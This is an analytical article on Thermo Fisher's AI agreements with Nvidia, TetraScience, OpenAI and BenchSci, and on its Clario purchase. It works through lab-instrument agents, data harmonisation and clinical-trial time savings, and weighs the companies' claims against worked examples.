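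Nvidia's release refers to "multi-agent systems", so there might be separate agents for the protocol, the run and quality control. These agents could share one language model, each with its own instructions and list of commands. On DGX Spark, sharing a model saves memory and makes better use of the bandwidth, because the GPU can read the parameters once and produce a token for each agent. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* reports about 924 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model running 128 requests at once, far above the ceiling of 68 for one user.

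However, each request then gets only about 7 tokens per second. In *SiliconBench*'s tests with agent tasks, 16 simultaneous requests raised the small model's total output about fourfold with vLLM, so each request ran at roughly a quarter of its normal speed. One DGX Spark could therefore serve several instruments if their agents can wait, but agents that handle quality control often can't.

### What BioNeMo can interpret

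BioNeMo includes models, so Thermo Fisher's description fits it better than it fits NeMo. But BioNeMo is a whole development platform, and most of it, including the RNA and drug-design tools that Nvidia added in January, deals with molecules. The users Nvidia lists include companies that model proteins, DNA and possible drugs. The typical input is a DNA or protein sequence written as letters, or a description of a small molecule's atoms and bonds.

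A cytometer produces a table of light intensities and a set of pictures, and none of the January tools is made for these. A model that predicts RNA structure, for example, can't determine whether a T cell is alive. Yet Nvidia doesn't limit its promise of "real-time, autonomous interpretation" to particular instruments.

For some instruments, keeping this promise would take only one extra step. Once the usual software has matched a mass spectrometer's signals to known proteins, BioNeMo models could use those proteins' sequences to predict, for example, their shapes or which molecules might bind to them. A sequencing machine outputs DNA or RNA sequences almost directly.

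For the CytPix, someone would have to build a new model. BioNeMo's ready-made training procedures might help, but they are meant for biological foundation models, which are large and trained on broad data, and a small image classifier needs nothing so elaborate. The hardest thing to get would be images that experts have labelled as live, dying, dead or debris. The model would also need the context of each measurement, such as which dye was in which channel, and instruments from different makers record this in different file formats.

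If the laboratory also wanted to replace DMSO with a less toxic molecule, BioNeMo's chemistry tools could help to search for candidates and check that chemists can make them. The laboratory would then test the candidates on real cells with the cytometer. This is close to Nvidia's idea of a lab-in-the-loop, but here BioNeMo proposes molecules for the experiment, and other software reads the instrument.

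### From the research goal to the next experiment

With all the layers in place, a scientist might start the T cell experiment by typing an instruction to find the DMSO concentration that preserves the most T cells. Thermo Fisher promises in its release that the instruments will have "an intuitive user experience". A good agent would flag the goal as incomplete. Cells can look intact just after thawing and still die within a day, so the answer may depend on when the laboratory counts them. The scientist has to decide when to count, how many donors' cells to use up and how large a difference would be worth acting on.

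The agent then drafts the protocol. It puts the 24 samples in random order so that slow drift in the instrument isn't mistaken for an effect of DMSO. It also adds controls, such as undyed cells and heat-killed cells, which show how dead cells appear on this instrument. A language model can do this quite well and still choose two dyes whose colours overlap, so a scientist should check the draft before the experiment starts. A person then freezes, thaws and stains the cells, unless the laboratory has robots for these steps. The software would save an hour or two of planning, but nearly all the manual work would remain.

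A technician fills the fluid tanks, empties the waste, measures calibration beads and loads the samples. The agent then sends the settings and starts the first measurement. Nvidia promises this kind of control for the NeMo agents, but in Somers's example AI guides the analysis and makes recommendations without operating the cytometer. The technician should approve the detector settings, because if the detectors are too sensitive, bright cells all get the same maximum value and no later analysis can separate them.

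Quality control has to work within the 25 seconds each sample takes. Suppose the flow drops from 2,000 cells per second to 600 during the ninth sample. A simple rule can pause the pump at once without a language model. The model is useful afterwards, when it can combine the flow rate with the camera's pictures and the history of the run. If the pictures show clumps, the agent can order a rinse and measure the sample again. If the rinse fails, a person has to clear the blockage.

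A sample with too much DMSO may contain few cells because most have died and broken apart. That low count is a real result. If an agent mistakes it for a fault and discards the sample, high concentrations will look safer than they are. The laboratory could prevent this by letting the agent flag samples but never discard them. A scientist would then decide whether to keep each flagged sample, preferably before seeing its DMSO concentration.

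Next, software sorts the cells into groups. Traditionally, a scientist does this by gating, which means plotting one measurement against another and drawing boundaries around the groups. Software can draw the boundaries too, and the pictures of the cells allow a further check. When a live cell sticks to a dead one, the detectors register a single object that glows with the dye for dead cells, so the live cell goes uncounted. An image classifier on DGX Spark could find such pairs. People still have to label the pictures used to train it, and they should review its uncertain cases whenever a new donor's cells arrive, because those cells may look different from the ones in the training pictures.

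Finally, the agent proposes the next experiment. Suppose 79% of the T cells survived at 6% DMSO, 81% at 8% and 74% at 10%. With three repeats, the difference between the first two could easily be chance, so the agent could sensibly propose testing concentrations from 5% to 9% with more repeats and more donors. A standard statistical program could make the same choice, probably more reliably than a language model, and the agent could call it as another tool.

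The scientist may decline because patients receive the DMSO together with the cells, and it can cause side effects. A doctor might therefore prefer 6% even if further tests confirmed that 8% saves slightly more cells. The agent could consider side effects only if someone had included them in the goal.

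## What does the TetraScience agreement add?

In the T cell experiment, the agent could compare DMSO concentrations only if someone had told it which concentration was in each tube. A cytometer doesn't measure DMSO, so this information would usually be in a notebook or a spreadsheet. TetraScience, a software company in Boston, collects instrument files, converts them to a common structure and attaches this kind of information. Its agreement with Thermo Fisher therefore addresses a problem that the Nvidia deal mostly leaves unsolved.

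### Incompatible files and missing context

Each maker of mass spectrometers has its own file format. Thermo Fisher's machines write .raw files, Bruker's write .d and Sciex's write .wiff. Even .raw files from different makers are incompatible, according to the Data Curation Network, a group of research data specialists. Many formats are also proprietary, so a laboratory may need the maker's software to open them. TetraScience's *The Tetra Way of Making Data Vendor-agnostic and AI-ready* (2025) describes researchers who had to go into the laboratory during COVID restrictions because only the computers there had the necessary software.

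Plain text files avoid this problem but have no fixed structure. If someone adds a comment above a table, a program that expects the first number on line 12 may stop or read the wrong value.

Proteomics researchers have solved part of the format problem themselves. The analysis program DIA-NN accepts files from all three makers, as the blogger eneskemalergin notes in *Vendor-Locked MS Files and Open Formats, a Collision*. Laboratories can also use the ProteoWizard tools to convert their files to an open format. *Employing ProteoWizard to Convert Raw Mass Spectrometry Data* (Holman, 2014) gives instructions. But converting a file does not recover information that nobody entered at the instrument.

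### From a raw file to a harmonised record

Data harmonisation means converting files from different instruments into one documented structure, with their context attached. Suppose the London proteomics laboratory used TetraScience's platform and measured one of its mixtures of human, yeast and *E. coli* proteins. The mass spectrometer would write a .raw file with thousands of spectra, each a list of mass-to-charge ratios and signal intensities.

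1. The laboratory uploads the file to TetraScience's cloud storage.
2. A parser, which is a program written for that type of file, translates the maker's field names into TetraScience's. It writes the result as JSON, a text format with labelled fields, following a template that TetraScience calls its Intermediate Data Schema.
3. Large blocks of numbers, such as the spectra, can go into separate files in a compact open format called Parquet, which TetraScience does to keep the JSON file small.
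4. The platform adds the record to database tables, so a scientist can search thousands of runs at once.
5. Someone links the record to the laboratory's notebook and inventory system, which contain most of the missing context.

The table shows what a useful record of this run would contain. Most of the fields come from TetraScience's *Understanding IDS Design*. The calibration field comes from *LC-MS Metadata Attributes*, the rules of HuBMAP, a project that maps the cells of the human body. The last column shows where each value usually comes from, though this varies between laboratories.

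| Field | Entry for this run | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| System | Instrument model, software version | Raw file |
| Method | Flow rate, solvents, scan settings | Mostly the raw file |
| Run | Date, time, place in the queue | Raw file |
| Sample | Ratio of human, yeast and *E. coli* protein | Notebook |
| Preparation | Enzymes, beads, whether the operator selected peptides with phosphate groups | Notebook |
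| Experiment | Purpose, controls, repeat number | Notebook |
| Calibration | Time since the last calibration | Service log |
| Result | Protein amounts and the thresholds behind them | Analysis software |
| Related file | Link to the original .raw file | TetraScience's platform |

A model needs the four middle fields, from sample to calibration, to learn anything reliable from the spectra. Without the ratios, it may treat a doubling of yeast protein as a biological effect when a scientist added twice as much. Without a record that the operator selected peptides with phosphate groups, it will infer that nearly every protein in the cell carries them. The calibration date helps separate a real decline in a protein from slow drift in the instrument. Some research organisations therefore make such context compulsory. For example, CZ Biohub's *Work in Progress Mass Spectrometry Schema* requires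 all the organisation's mass spectrometry sites to record data about samples, experiments and projects.

A harmonised record can still be wrong. TetraScience's *What IDS Is (and Is Not)* explains that the schema will store a mislabelled sample or a negative concentration if that is what the instrument produced. (The company's 2025 article suggests otherwise, giving "a number must be positive" as an example of a schema rule.) Keeping the odd value is sensible, because a negative concentration can indicate a bad calibration. But other software, or a person, then has to check the values before a model trains on them or an agent acts on them.

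### What the companies agreed

TetraScience (2026) announced the agreement on 12 January, the same day as the Nvidia deal, though some copies of the release are dated 13 January. Fierce Biotech reported the agreement as a separate deal, and Buntz wrote that it would focus more on data stored in incompatible formats than on automating instruments.

TetraScience will connect Thermo Fisher's instruments and informatics products to its own platform. The work will start with selected workflows at certain global drug companies, several of which already use products from both companies. Thermo Fisher and TetraScience will also jointly offer customers combined products. They didn't name the workflows or the drug companies, or give any financial figure or dates.

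The two companies had worked together before. TetraScience (2021) announced a partnership that June to link its platform to Momentum, Thermo Fisher's software for scheduling automated laboratory work. By 2023, TetraScience also had a schema for Chromeleon, Thermo Fisher's chromatography software. The 2026 agreement therefore probably adds more to joint selling and the number of connected products than to the basic technology.

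TetraScience had also announced its own collaboration with Nvidia before either company's January deal with Thermo Fisher. Each pair of companies therefore has a separate agreement, but none of the three has published a design that combines them all. Somers describes TetraScience's technology as cloud-based, while the Nvidia plan begins with a computer on the bench. An agent that has to react to a blocked cytometer within 25 seconds would presumably read the instrument directly. The harmonised records would be more useful afterwards, for comparing the run with older ones and for training models.

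### The Foundry, the Factory and Nemotron

TetraScience's "Scientific Data Foundry" harmonises the data. Its "Scientific Use Case Factory" is a set of applications that use the harmonised data for particular jobs, such as choosing a cell line or reviewing chromatography results. A third product, Tetra AI, guides scientists through this work and makes recommendations.

TetraScience also places its own staff, whom it calls "Sciborgs", with customers. It says they have advanced scientific training and data modelling skills, and describes them as "integral" to customers' success. The product therefore includes a good deal of consulting. This makes sense because software can rename a field but often can't match a file with an unclear name, such as test_final_2.raw, to the right notebook page.

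One of the Factory's applications, CRO Connect, handles reports from contract research organisations. These often arrive as PDFs, which store a table only as text placed at certain points on a page. According to Millar's *How TetraScience accelerates biopharma with production-ready data and scientific intelligence*, an article on the website of TetraScience's partner Databricks, CRO Connect extracts the results with Nvidia's Nemotron Parse. A language model then flags anomalies.

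*NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) describes an earlier version of this model. It has 885 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that strain a DGX Spark. It takes an image of a page and produces the text, along with each block's position and a label such as "table" or "caption". NVIDIA added a separate label for charts in version 2.0.

Interpreting a chart is harder than finding it on the page. Nvidia's January release says TetraScience is integrating Nemotron models "to extract scientific knowledge from graphs, charts and figures", but doesn't explain how. TetraScience could plausibly use a method like that of Edison Scientific, another company that uses Nemotron Parse. According to Nvidia, Edison's software uses the figures' positions from Nemotron Parse to cut them out of the page, and a larger model that accepts images then interprets them.

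Suppose a report has a bar chart of a liver enzyme at four doses of a drug. If the page also has a table, the software can copy the numbers. Otherwise the larger model has to estimate each bar's height against the axis. If the cut-out misses the axis, the bars have no scale, and if the model treats a logarithmic scale as linear, its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. A drug company would do better to ask the CRO for the original data, and to use chart reading for old reports whose data nobody can find.

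### How neutral is TetraScience?

TetraScience calls its platform "vendor-agnostic", meaning it works with instruments from any maker. A laboratory with mass spectrometers from Thermo Fisher, Bruker and Sciex could search all its runs together, and could buy its next instrument from a different maker without rebuilding its database. Harmonising the data wouldn't make the measurements comparable, though. Two instruments can give quite different intensities for the same sample, so the laboratory would still have to run the same reference samples on both.

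The best available figures suggest that the platform can collect files from nearly all instruments but harmonise files from far fewer. Three drug companies gave TetraScience lists of their instruments in or after 2024. On average, TetraScience could connect to over 95% of the instruments, but its schemas initially covered only about 60%. At those rates, a company with 1,000 instruments would have had about 350 sending files to the cloud that the platform couldn't yet convert. TetraScience has since had time to add schemas, so it would be useful for a buyer to ask what percentage they cover now, broken down by instrument maker.

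A common schema may also be less uniform than the term suggests. TetraScience says in *Creating data in the Allotrope Simple Model (ASM) at scale* (2023) that its schemas typically follow the source system. Data from Chromeleon and from Empower, a competing chromatography program made by Waters, may therefore arrive in two layouts that share many building blocks. A scientist comparing peaks from both could still need to convert the data again.

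Partnership with the industry's largest supplier could make TetraScience's platform less neutral, even if no one breaks a promise. TetraScience has a limited number of engineers, and if they work on Thermo Fisher's instruments first, customers with other instruments will wait longer for parsers. Competitors such as Danaher, which owns Sciex, may also hesitate to share details of their file formats with a company that sells alongside Thermo Fisher. Thermo Fisher's sales staff have little reason to recommend a combined product that makes it easier to switch to Bruker.

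There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, and TetraScience has a strong reason to prevent it, because a drug company that bought only from Thermo Fisher would need TetraScience much less. Thermo Fisher already offers its own Connect platform, with cloud storage, analysis apps and remote scheduling of instruments, and says it works with a laboratory's existing equipment. Its decision to work with TetraScience anyway suggests that large customers want a data supplier that doesn't make the instruments.

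### Open standards

Customers can protect themselves by keeping their data in a format that no single company controls. The most relevant format for drug companies comes from the Allotrope Foundation, which drug companies and instrument and software makers founded to simplify the exchange of laboratory data. After about a decade of work, the foundation developed the Allotrope Simple Model to speed up adoption, according to *Rise of the Allotrope Simple Model* (2024). It has since made these models free to use.

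| | mzML | Allotrope Simple Model | TetraScience's schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained by | A proteomics standards group | Allotrope Foundation | TetraScience |
| Covers | Mass spectrometry | Many laboratory techniques | Systems that TetraScience supports |
| Layout follows | The mass spectrum | The technique, such as liquid chromatography | Usually the source system |
| Main weakness | Limited context about the experiment | Omits some details specific to a maker | One company writes the schemas and parsers |

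Allotrope's model is better for comparing data from different instrument makers, because all liquid chromatography data can share a layout. TetraScience's schemas keep more of the original information, which helps when someone later needs an unusual instrument setting. A customer can use both formats, since TetraScience converts its records to Allotrope's and says it has tested this for more than 1,500 instruments. TetraScience's schemas use open file types, so a customer who stopped using the company could still read old records but would need new parsers for new data.

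Writing those parsers may be cheaper than TetraScience's marketing implies. Allotropy is a free collection of parsers that convert instrument files to Allotrope's format. According to Pistoia Alliance's *Allotropy Open-Source Project*, a parser typically takes 20 to 30 hours to build, and 30 more would bring the collection to about 70% of typical scientific uses. Those 30 would take one developer 600 to 900 hours, or four to five months. The estimate relies on requests from customers of Benchling, a software company that wants the parsers, and it doesn't cover repairs when instrument makers change their file formats. Even so, a large drug company could easily afford this work. The remaining 30% and the links to notebooks would probably cost much more.

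Open formats are still developing. HUPO-PSI, the proteomics standards group, has specified mzPeak, which stores mass spectrometry runs in Parquet files, as TetraScience does with its large arrays. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit group of life science companies, is trying to write analytical methods in a form that any maker's software can use, but the first phase of the project covers only two methods. An autonomous laboratory would need methods in such a form because its agents have to send instructions to instruments as well as read their results.

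### Customers and results since January

Neither company appears to have published a result from the agreement. The clearest new customer for TetraScience is the agricultural company Syngenta, which will use the Foundry for data from chromatography, mass spectrometry and other systems in its crop protection research. TetraScience's *Syngenta Deploys Tetra OS to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Industrial-Scale Data Automation* (2026) lists Thermo Fisher among TetraScience's partners but doesn't mention it having a role in the project. The April announcement describes plans but reports no measured benefits. Bayer and Takeda are also customers, but both signed up before January.

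Millar reports large savings at other companies without naming them. One drug company cut the time it spent reviewing each CRO study by 80%, from two or three hours to between 20 and 40 minutes. That reduction is believable for a task that consists largely of copying numbers out of PDFs. But Millar introduces the same product as a solution to "days and often weeks" of work per study, far more than the two or three hours the customer measured.

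Millar writes that software for reviewing chromatography results saves experts up to 198,000 hours a year, and that a modern laboratory runs 10,000 to 20,000 tests annually. In a single laboratory, this would mean saving about 10 to 20 hours per test. The figure makes sense only for a company with many laboratories, and Millar doesn't say how many.

Cell lines are populations of identical cells that produce biological drugs. Millar writes that TetraScience's software reduced the time to develop one from 6–8 months to 2.5 months. The software combines data from several instruments and uses AI models, some of them Nvidia's, to rank the candidate cells. TetraScience's *Why AI Agents Need Better Scientific Data* (June 2026) gives the same 2.5 months but calls the system a "working demonstration". The paper doesn't name a drug company that has taken a cell line chosen this way into manufacturing,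 where an unstable one would show up.

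## What does the OpenAI agreement do for clinical trials?

Thermo Fisher made its agreement with OpenAI partly to help PPD, its contract research organisation, run trials faster. The agreement came three months before the Nvidia deal and has little to do with laboratory instruments.

### What the companies agreed

Thermo Fisher Scientific announced on 16 October 2025 that it was building OpenAI's models into its product development, service delivery, dealings with customers and internal operations. One of the first areas is PPD, where the company aims to shorten trials significantly. It also plans to add the models to Accelerator, a service in which it can manufacture a customer's drug and run the trials. Thermo Fisher's staff get ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot.

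Accelerator mainly serves small companies. About 90% of its customers are biotech companies, according to Jennifer Cannon, who heads sales for Thermo Fisher's drug manufacturing business (*Thermo Fisher Launches OpenAI Partnership at CPHI Frankfurt 2025*, Pharmaceutical Technology, 2025). Many such companies have no factory or trial staff of their own.

The announcement doesn't specify the price, the timetable, how long the agreement lasts, which models Thermo Fisher will use or whether the deal is exclusive. OpenAI can evidently still make deals with some other companies, because the drug maker Lundbeck announced its own agreement with OpenAI the same month, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Thermo Fisher, Lundbeck Announce New OpenAI Partnerships Advancing AI in Drug Development* (2025). Thermo Fisher also didn't say whether patients' records may pass through OpenAI's models, which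 a drug company that hires PPD would want to know.

The same article, from 28 October, described Accelerator as "now featuring OpenAI integration". In an interview published a day later, Cannon said "we're planning to use it" in trials and manufacturing. Cannon's version is more believable because the agreement was less than two weeks old.

### What a language model can speed up

Suppose PPD runs a Phase III trial of a heart failure drug. Phase III trials are large and are usually the last test before approval. This one needs 3,000 patients at 200 hospitals, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year.

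A trial starts with a protocol, which sets who can join, what treatment they get and what the doctors measure. A language model can draft much of it from earlier protocols, but a better trial design could save more time than faster writing. In Applied Clinical Trials' *AI Agents, Patient-Centered Design, and the Future of Clinical Trial Execution* (2026), Krishna Cheriath, PPD's head of digital and AI, puts smarter design first among the opportunities for AI. PPD's tool for this, StudyGage, draws on more than 60,000 patient decisions about whether to join a study, according to Thermo Fisher's *Drug Development Digital Solutions*. If StudyGage showed that monthly overnight hospital stays would put off half the candidates, the drug company could replace some of the stays with day visits before finalizing the protocol.

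PPD then chooses the hospitals. This is mostly a forecasting problem, and PPD was using machine learning for it well before the OpenAI deal. Thermo Fisher (2022) announced TrueCast, a tool developed with the software company Medidata to improve the choice of sites and speed up enrolment. A language model could help by reading the hospitals' answers to questionnaires, but it has no obvious advantage in predicting how many patients each hospital will recruit.

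Start-up involves much more writing. Every patient has to sign a consent form, for example, and each hospital may want its own wording. The model can draft the form from the protocol, a template and the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug. But it can't make an ethics committee meet sooner or a hospital's lawyers accept a contract.

For recruitment, PPD offers software that compares health records with the trial's criteria and rates how likely each patient is to enrol. Fujitsu Japan tested a similar approach with the American company Paradigm and cut manual record reviews by about 89%, according to SelectScience's *AI speeds clinical trial screening*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and a hospital should first find out how many suitable patients are among the records that staff no longer read.

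Applied Clinical Trials also summarises a comparison of models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral on 200 pairings of invented patients and studies. The models reached the same overall verdict every time. They disagreed on individual criteria, mainly when a record lacked evidence and the answer could switch between "Uncertain" and "Not included". If the heart failure trial requires healthy kidneys and a patient hasn't had a kidney test for two years, "Uncertain" could lead a nurse to order the test, while "Not included" could mean that nobody ever calls the patient. The comparison suggests that a competitor of PPD could do this job about as well with another company's model, but it doesn't establish that either model was right, since both could make the same mistake.

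Patients also have to be willing and able to take part. Cheriath gives the example of people who care for children or elderly relatives and can't get to a hospital in time, and says that even the best AI doesn't solve this.

Follow-up depends even less on software. If each patient takes the drug for a year, the trial can't end until a year after the last one joins. Some trials instead wait for a set number of events, such as deaths or hospital admissions. If 10% of patients a year have an event and the trial needs 450, the wait with all 3,000 patients enrolled is

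450 events ÷ (3,000 patients × 0.10 events per patient per year) = 1.5 years.

With 4,500 patients, the follow-up would take one year, but PPD would have to recruit another 1,500 people. So AI can shorten the follow-up of such a trial only by making recruitment easier.

Meanwhile, PPD checks the data for errors. A simple rule can find a patient whose blood pressure reading is dated after their death. A language model is more useful for free text, where it could find a doctor's note that a patient "fainted in the shower" when nobody recorded fainting as a side effect. The hospital still has to answer any question this raises. Cheriath thinks AI could also take over some of the hospitals' data entry, which would leave staff more time for patients.

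At the end of a trial, a medical writer turns the statisticians' tables into a clinical study report for regulators. This task suits a language model best, because the facts are already in the tables and the report follows a standard structure. The drug maker Merck worked with the consultancy McKinsey to develop an application for drafting these reports.

### How much of the total could it save?

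The table divides the heart failure trial into stages. The durations are round figures for illustration, and real trials differ widely. The third column lists only work that the next stage has to wait for, because writing a document faster doesn't shorten a trial if the document then sits unused.

| Stage | Months | Writing and checking that holds up the trial | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
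| Protocol | 4 | 2 | Agreeing on the design |
| Site selection and start-up | 6 | 2 | Contracts, ethics approval |
| Recruitment | 18 | 0 | Finding willing patients |
| Follow-up after the last patient joins | 12 | 0 | The year of treatment |
| Data cleaning | 3 | 1 | Answers from hospitals |
| Analysis and report | 5 | 3 | Statistics, expert review |
| Total | 48 | 8 | |

Cannon said that trials can require 10,000 to 15,000 documents and reports, and that Thermo Fisher had been modelling time savings of 25% to 60% with OpenAI. Applied to the eight months of writing and checking, this gives

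8 × 0.25 = 2 months to 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 months,

or 4% to 10% of the trial. If the model wrote everything instantly and nobody had to check it, the saving would still be only 17%.

Cheriath is "very confident" of living to see trials become 30% to 40% shorter, which would save 14 to 19 months in this example. The stages other than recruitment and follow-up take 18 months in total, so even eliminating them wouldn't save 19 months. Saving that much would require PPD to recruit faster or the drug company to accept a shorter treatment period. Recruiting the patients in 12 months instead of 18 would save more time than the most optimistic estimate for documents.

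Small time savings can still be valuable. Thermo Fisher's *Tufts Center Study Shows Significant Time Savings in Delivering Therapies to Patients* (2025) cites an estimate that each month of delay in Phase III can cost up to $8 million in lost revenue. Saving two months would be worth up to $16 million to the drug company, provided that nothing else, such as building a factory, was delaying the launch. The difference is smaller for patients. According to the same release, bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years on average, and 4.8 months is about 3% to 4% of that.

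### What PPD has deployed and measured

PPD's most specific figures are for documents. According to Thermo Fisher's *AI in Regulatory Medical Writing* (2025), AI shortens timelines by about 45% for consent forms, 45–70% for clinical study reports and 60–70% for the plain-language summaries that patients receive. These reductions are plausible for a first draft, but Thermo Fisher doesn't give the number of documents or the original times, or say whether the timelines end at the draft or at the approved version, which can come much later.

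Clinical Leader's *Accelerating Chronic Disease Clinical Study Reports With AI-Enabled Medical Writing*, a summary of a PPD white paper, gives the same 45–70%, provided that the source data is ready, the templates suit the document, and there are clear rules about who checks what. A trial with late or messy data would presumably save less.

PPD had been more doubtful a year earlier. Thermo Fisher's *Harnessing Generative AI for Clinical Trial Documentation* (2024) argued that language models were no "silver bullet" for this kind of writing, because trials produce new and highly nuanced information unlike the text the models learned from. PPD now partly addresses this problem by giving the model the relevant tables and source documents for each draft, so the model's training data doesn't need to include similar results.

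*The PPD Clinical Trial Forecasting Suite* (2025) gives Thermo Fisher's best-known figure, an average saving of 12 weeks per trial, or about 6% of the 48-month trial in the example. The suite predicts enrolment, delays and the best sites, and the figure is based on an analysis of more than 400 trials that PPD managed. However, Thermo Fisher launched the suite in November 2024 and published the figure in April 2025. Hardly any Phase III trial could have started and finished in those five months, so the analysis must rely mainly on older tools that went into the suite, or on forecasts. Thermo Fisher compares the result with "traditional" planning but doesn't describe how it made the comparison. If PPD used the older tools mostly in easier trials, part of the saving would be due to those trials being easier rather than to AI.

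The figure for Accelerator is even larger, at up to 34 months. Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that a company could save this much time from Phase I to Phase III by buying manufacturing and trials from one supplier. Thermo Fisher partly funded the research, which modelled cancer drugs. The estimated saving comes from better coordination, not from AI. For example, the factory knows early how many doses the hospitals will need.

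None of these three figures measures the effect of the OpenAI agreement. The forecasting and Tufts figures came out before it, and the document figures date from the month of the announcement. PPD may already have been using OpenAI's models for its documents by then, but Thermo Fisher doesn't say which model it used.

In a more recent interview, Thermo Fisher's *The next phase of clinical research is intelligent and human-led*, Cheriath lists AI agents that help write documents, AI checks of data quality, and a new Clinical Decision Suite that uses generative AI to combine information from different studies. Cheriath still describes OpenAI's contribution in the future tense, saying it "will accelerate and extend" this work. However, staff already have access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the easiest part of the agreement to deliver because OpenAI sells it as a finished product.

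The research firm ISG named PPD a leader in its 2026 report on digital services for the life sciences, but Thermo Fisher's announcement (2026) includes no measured reduction in time or cost.

The company's financial reports also provide little evidence of the agreement's effect on trials. Casper named OpenAI in his prepared remarks in January 2026 but not in July, according to The Motley Fool's *TMO Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said that clinical research had an excellent quarter and that Accelerator was winning many biotech customers, and he attributed its appeal to the combination of manufacturing and trials. Biotech companies were also spending more overall, so PPD's growth can't show whether its AI works.

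### How much people will check

The time saved depends on how much of the output people still check. Cheriath describes five levels of automation for office work, which are separate from the levels of laboratory autonomy. At Level 0, people do nearly everything. People and AI share the work at Level 1, and AI does most of it at Level 2, but a person checks every output at both levels. At Level 3, people check only samples, and at Level 4 the agents work alone. Cheriath expects every role in clinical trials to be between Levels 1 and 3 by about 2028, and none to reach Level 4 soon.

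Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 could save a lot of time but would let some errors through. If a trial has 12,000 documents and people check one in 20, they leave 11,400 unread. If 1% of the documents have errors, about 114 faulty ones would go out unchecked. Checking one in 20 may be acceptable for routine reminders to hospitals, which are nearly identical and easy to correct. It would be a bad way to check consent forms, because a single missing side effect can mislead every patient who signs the form.

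### Predicting which drugs will fail

Thermo Fisher also wants to use OpenAI's technology to help identify drugs that are unlikely to succeed. This could save far more than faster writing. If the heart failure drug doesn't work and its developer learns this before Phase III, the developer saves the whole 48 months and spares 3,000 patients a useless treatment.

These predictions are also much harder to test. Cheriath says PPD compares its models' output with decades of past trials before customers rely on that output. This comparison can be misleading for a language model, because the model's training data may include the results of those trials. The model would then seem to predict a failure when it was only reproducing a recorded result. A fair test would use trials that ended after the training data was collected, and PPD would have to record the predictions before the results came out.

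Wrong predictions of success are also easier to discover than wrong predictions of failure, because the trial goes ahead and fails. If the model wrongly predicts failure, the developer may drop a good drug, and nobody will run the trial that would have shown the mistake. Developers would therefore be wise to treat a predicted failure as a reason to look more closely at the drug, not as a decision to drop it.

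### Clario and the data from trials

Thermo Fisher has invested far more in trial data than in any OpenAI work it has disclosed. In late March 2026, it completed its purchase of Clario for about $9 billion, more than six times its annual research and development spending. Clario collects and processes data for trial endpoints, the results that show whether a treatment works. The data includes medical scans, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, breathing tests and patients' questionnaire answers.

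In the heart failure trial, the 200 hospitals might send their heart scans to Clario, whose specialists would measure them all by the same method. PPD already has records of which hospitals recruited well and how long each step took. With both kinds of data in one company, software could detect during the trial that a hospital's scans are often unusable, and PPD could retrain its staff before more patients were affected. Having the data in one company could also remove a handover between companies when PPD cleans it.

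PPD has also been adding other data. In April, Thermo Fisher (2026) announced access to insurance claims covering more than 270 million Americans, with names and other identifying details removed. Claims can show where people with heart failure live and which clinics treat them. They usually don't include test results, so PPD would still need health records to tell who qualifies for a trial.

Drug companies normally own the data from their trials, so Thermo Fisher's $9 billion purchase of Clario doesn't automatically give it data for training AI. Many drug companies would object if a supplier used their data to train a model that also helped their competitors. Clario's value for AI therefore depends on contracts that Thermo Fisher hasn't made public. Casper said in July that Clario had a strong first full quarter under Thermo Fisher, but he gave no separate sales figure.

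### Four agreements, four jobs

Thermo Fisher's fourth AI partner, BenchSci in Toronto, uses published studies to give advice about experiments and laboratory products. The four partners' jobs overlap very little.

| Partner | Announced | Main job | Example for the heart failure drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchSci | 30 September 2025 | Choosing experiments and products | Find an antibody that has worked in heart tissue |
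| OpenAI | 16 October 2025 | Trials and work with text | Draft the consent form |
| Nvidia | 12 January 2026 | Computing for instruments | Spot a blocked flow cytometer |
| TetraScience | 12 January 2026 | Converting and organising data | Put results from different instruments in one database |

BenchSci fits Thermo Fisher's business well because a scientist who has just learned which antibody to use needs to buy it, and Thermo Fisher sells antibodies. This gives the company a reason to favour its own products in the recommendations, so a scientist should check whether the software also shows competitors' antibodies and the evidence for them.

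On paper, as Somers writes, the four partners' "distinct but complementary" technologies together cover the whole path from planning an experiment to making a decision. But Somers doesn't describe any data passing from one partner's software to another's, and Thermo Fisher hasn't publicly demonstrated a system that connects all four. The closest thing to such a connection is TetraScience's separate collaboration with Nvidia, which doesn't involve OpenAI or BenchSci.

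In Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Thermo Fisher's VP of innovation on AI co-scientists, autonomous instruments*, Natraj Ram, the company's vice president of innovation, says that data, systems and workflows are "still fragmented" across organisations and stages of development, so much of the work of connecting them remains. Ram sees some promise in MCP, a standard that lets AI agents use other programs and look up information in a structured way. With it, an agent built on an OpenAI model could in principle search TetraScience's database for the laboratory results needed for an investigator's brochure. Someone would still have to give the agent access to the right records and make sure it didn't confuse two batches of the drug.

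## What has the collaboration produced, and who competes with it?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of an instrument from the Nvidia collaboration reaching a customer. Thermo Fisher reportedly promised the first ones for the second half of 2026, so it has less than a month left. Its competitor Danaher also has an agreement with Nvidia and plans to open an autonomous laboratory in early 2027.

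### The promise of autonomous instruments

In January, the companies described better-connected instruments and agents that would run experiments, but gave no dates. In April, Casper reported progress "toward the commercialization of new workflow solutions". This suggests that Thermo Fisher was getting closer to having something to sell, though the term is broad enough to cover a program that passes files between instruments. Casper also said the company would disclose more of its AI roadmap at its Investor Day on 20 May, according to Lab Manager's *Thermo Fisher Kicks Off 2026 with New Instruments* (2026).

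At that event, Pettiti apparently went much further. According to *What Thermo Fisher CEO Said at Investor Day* (Asuncion, 2026), an article on the investment website TIKR, he promised that a "first version of fully autonomous instruments" from the collaboration would be "deployed" to customers between July and December. In January, only Nvidia had talked about autonomy.

The quotation may be inaccurate, since Asuncion seems to be the only source for it. Quartr's *Thermo Fisher Scientific (TMO) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026), which draws on the transcript and slides, mentions Nvidia as a digital partner and new automation products, but not this promise. A short summary could easily omit one sentence from a six-hour event. Pettiti may also have said "automated", a much smaller promise, and been misheard as saying "autonomous".

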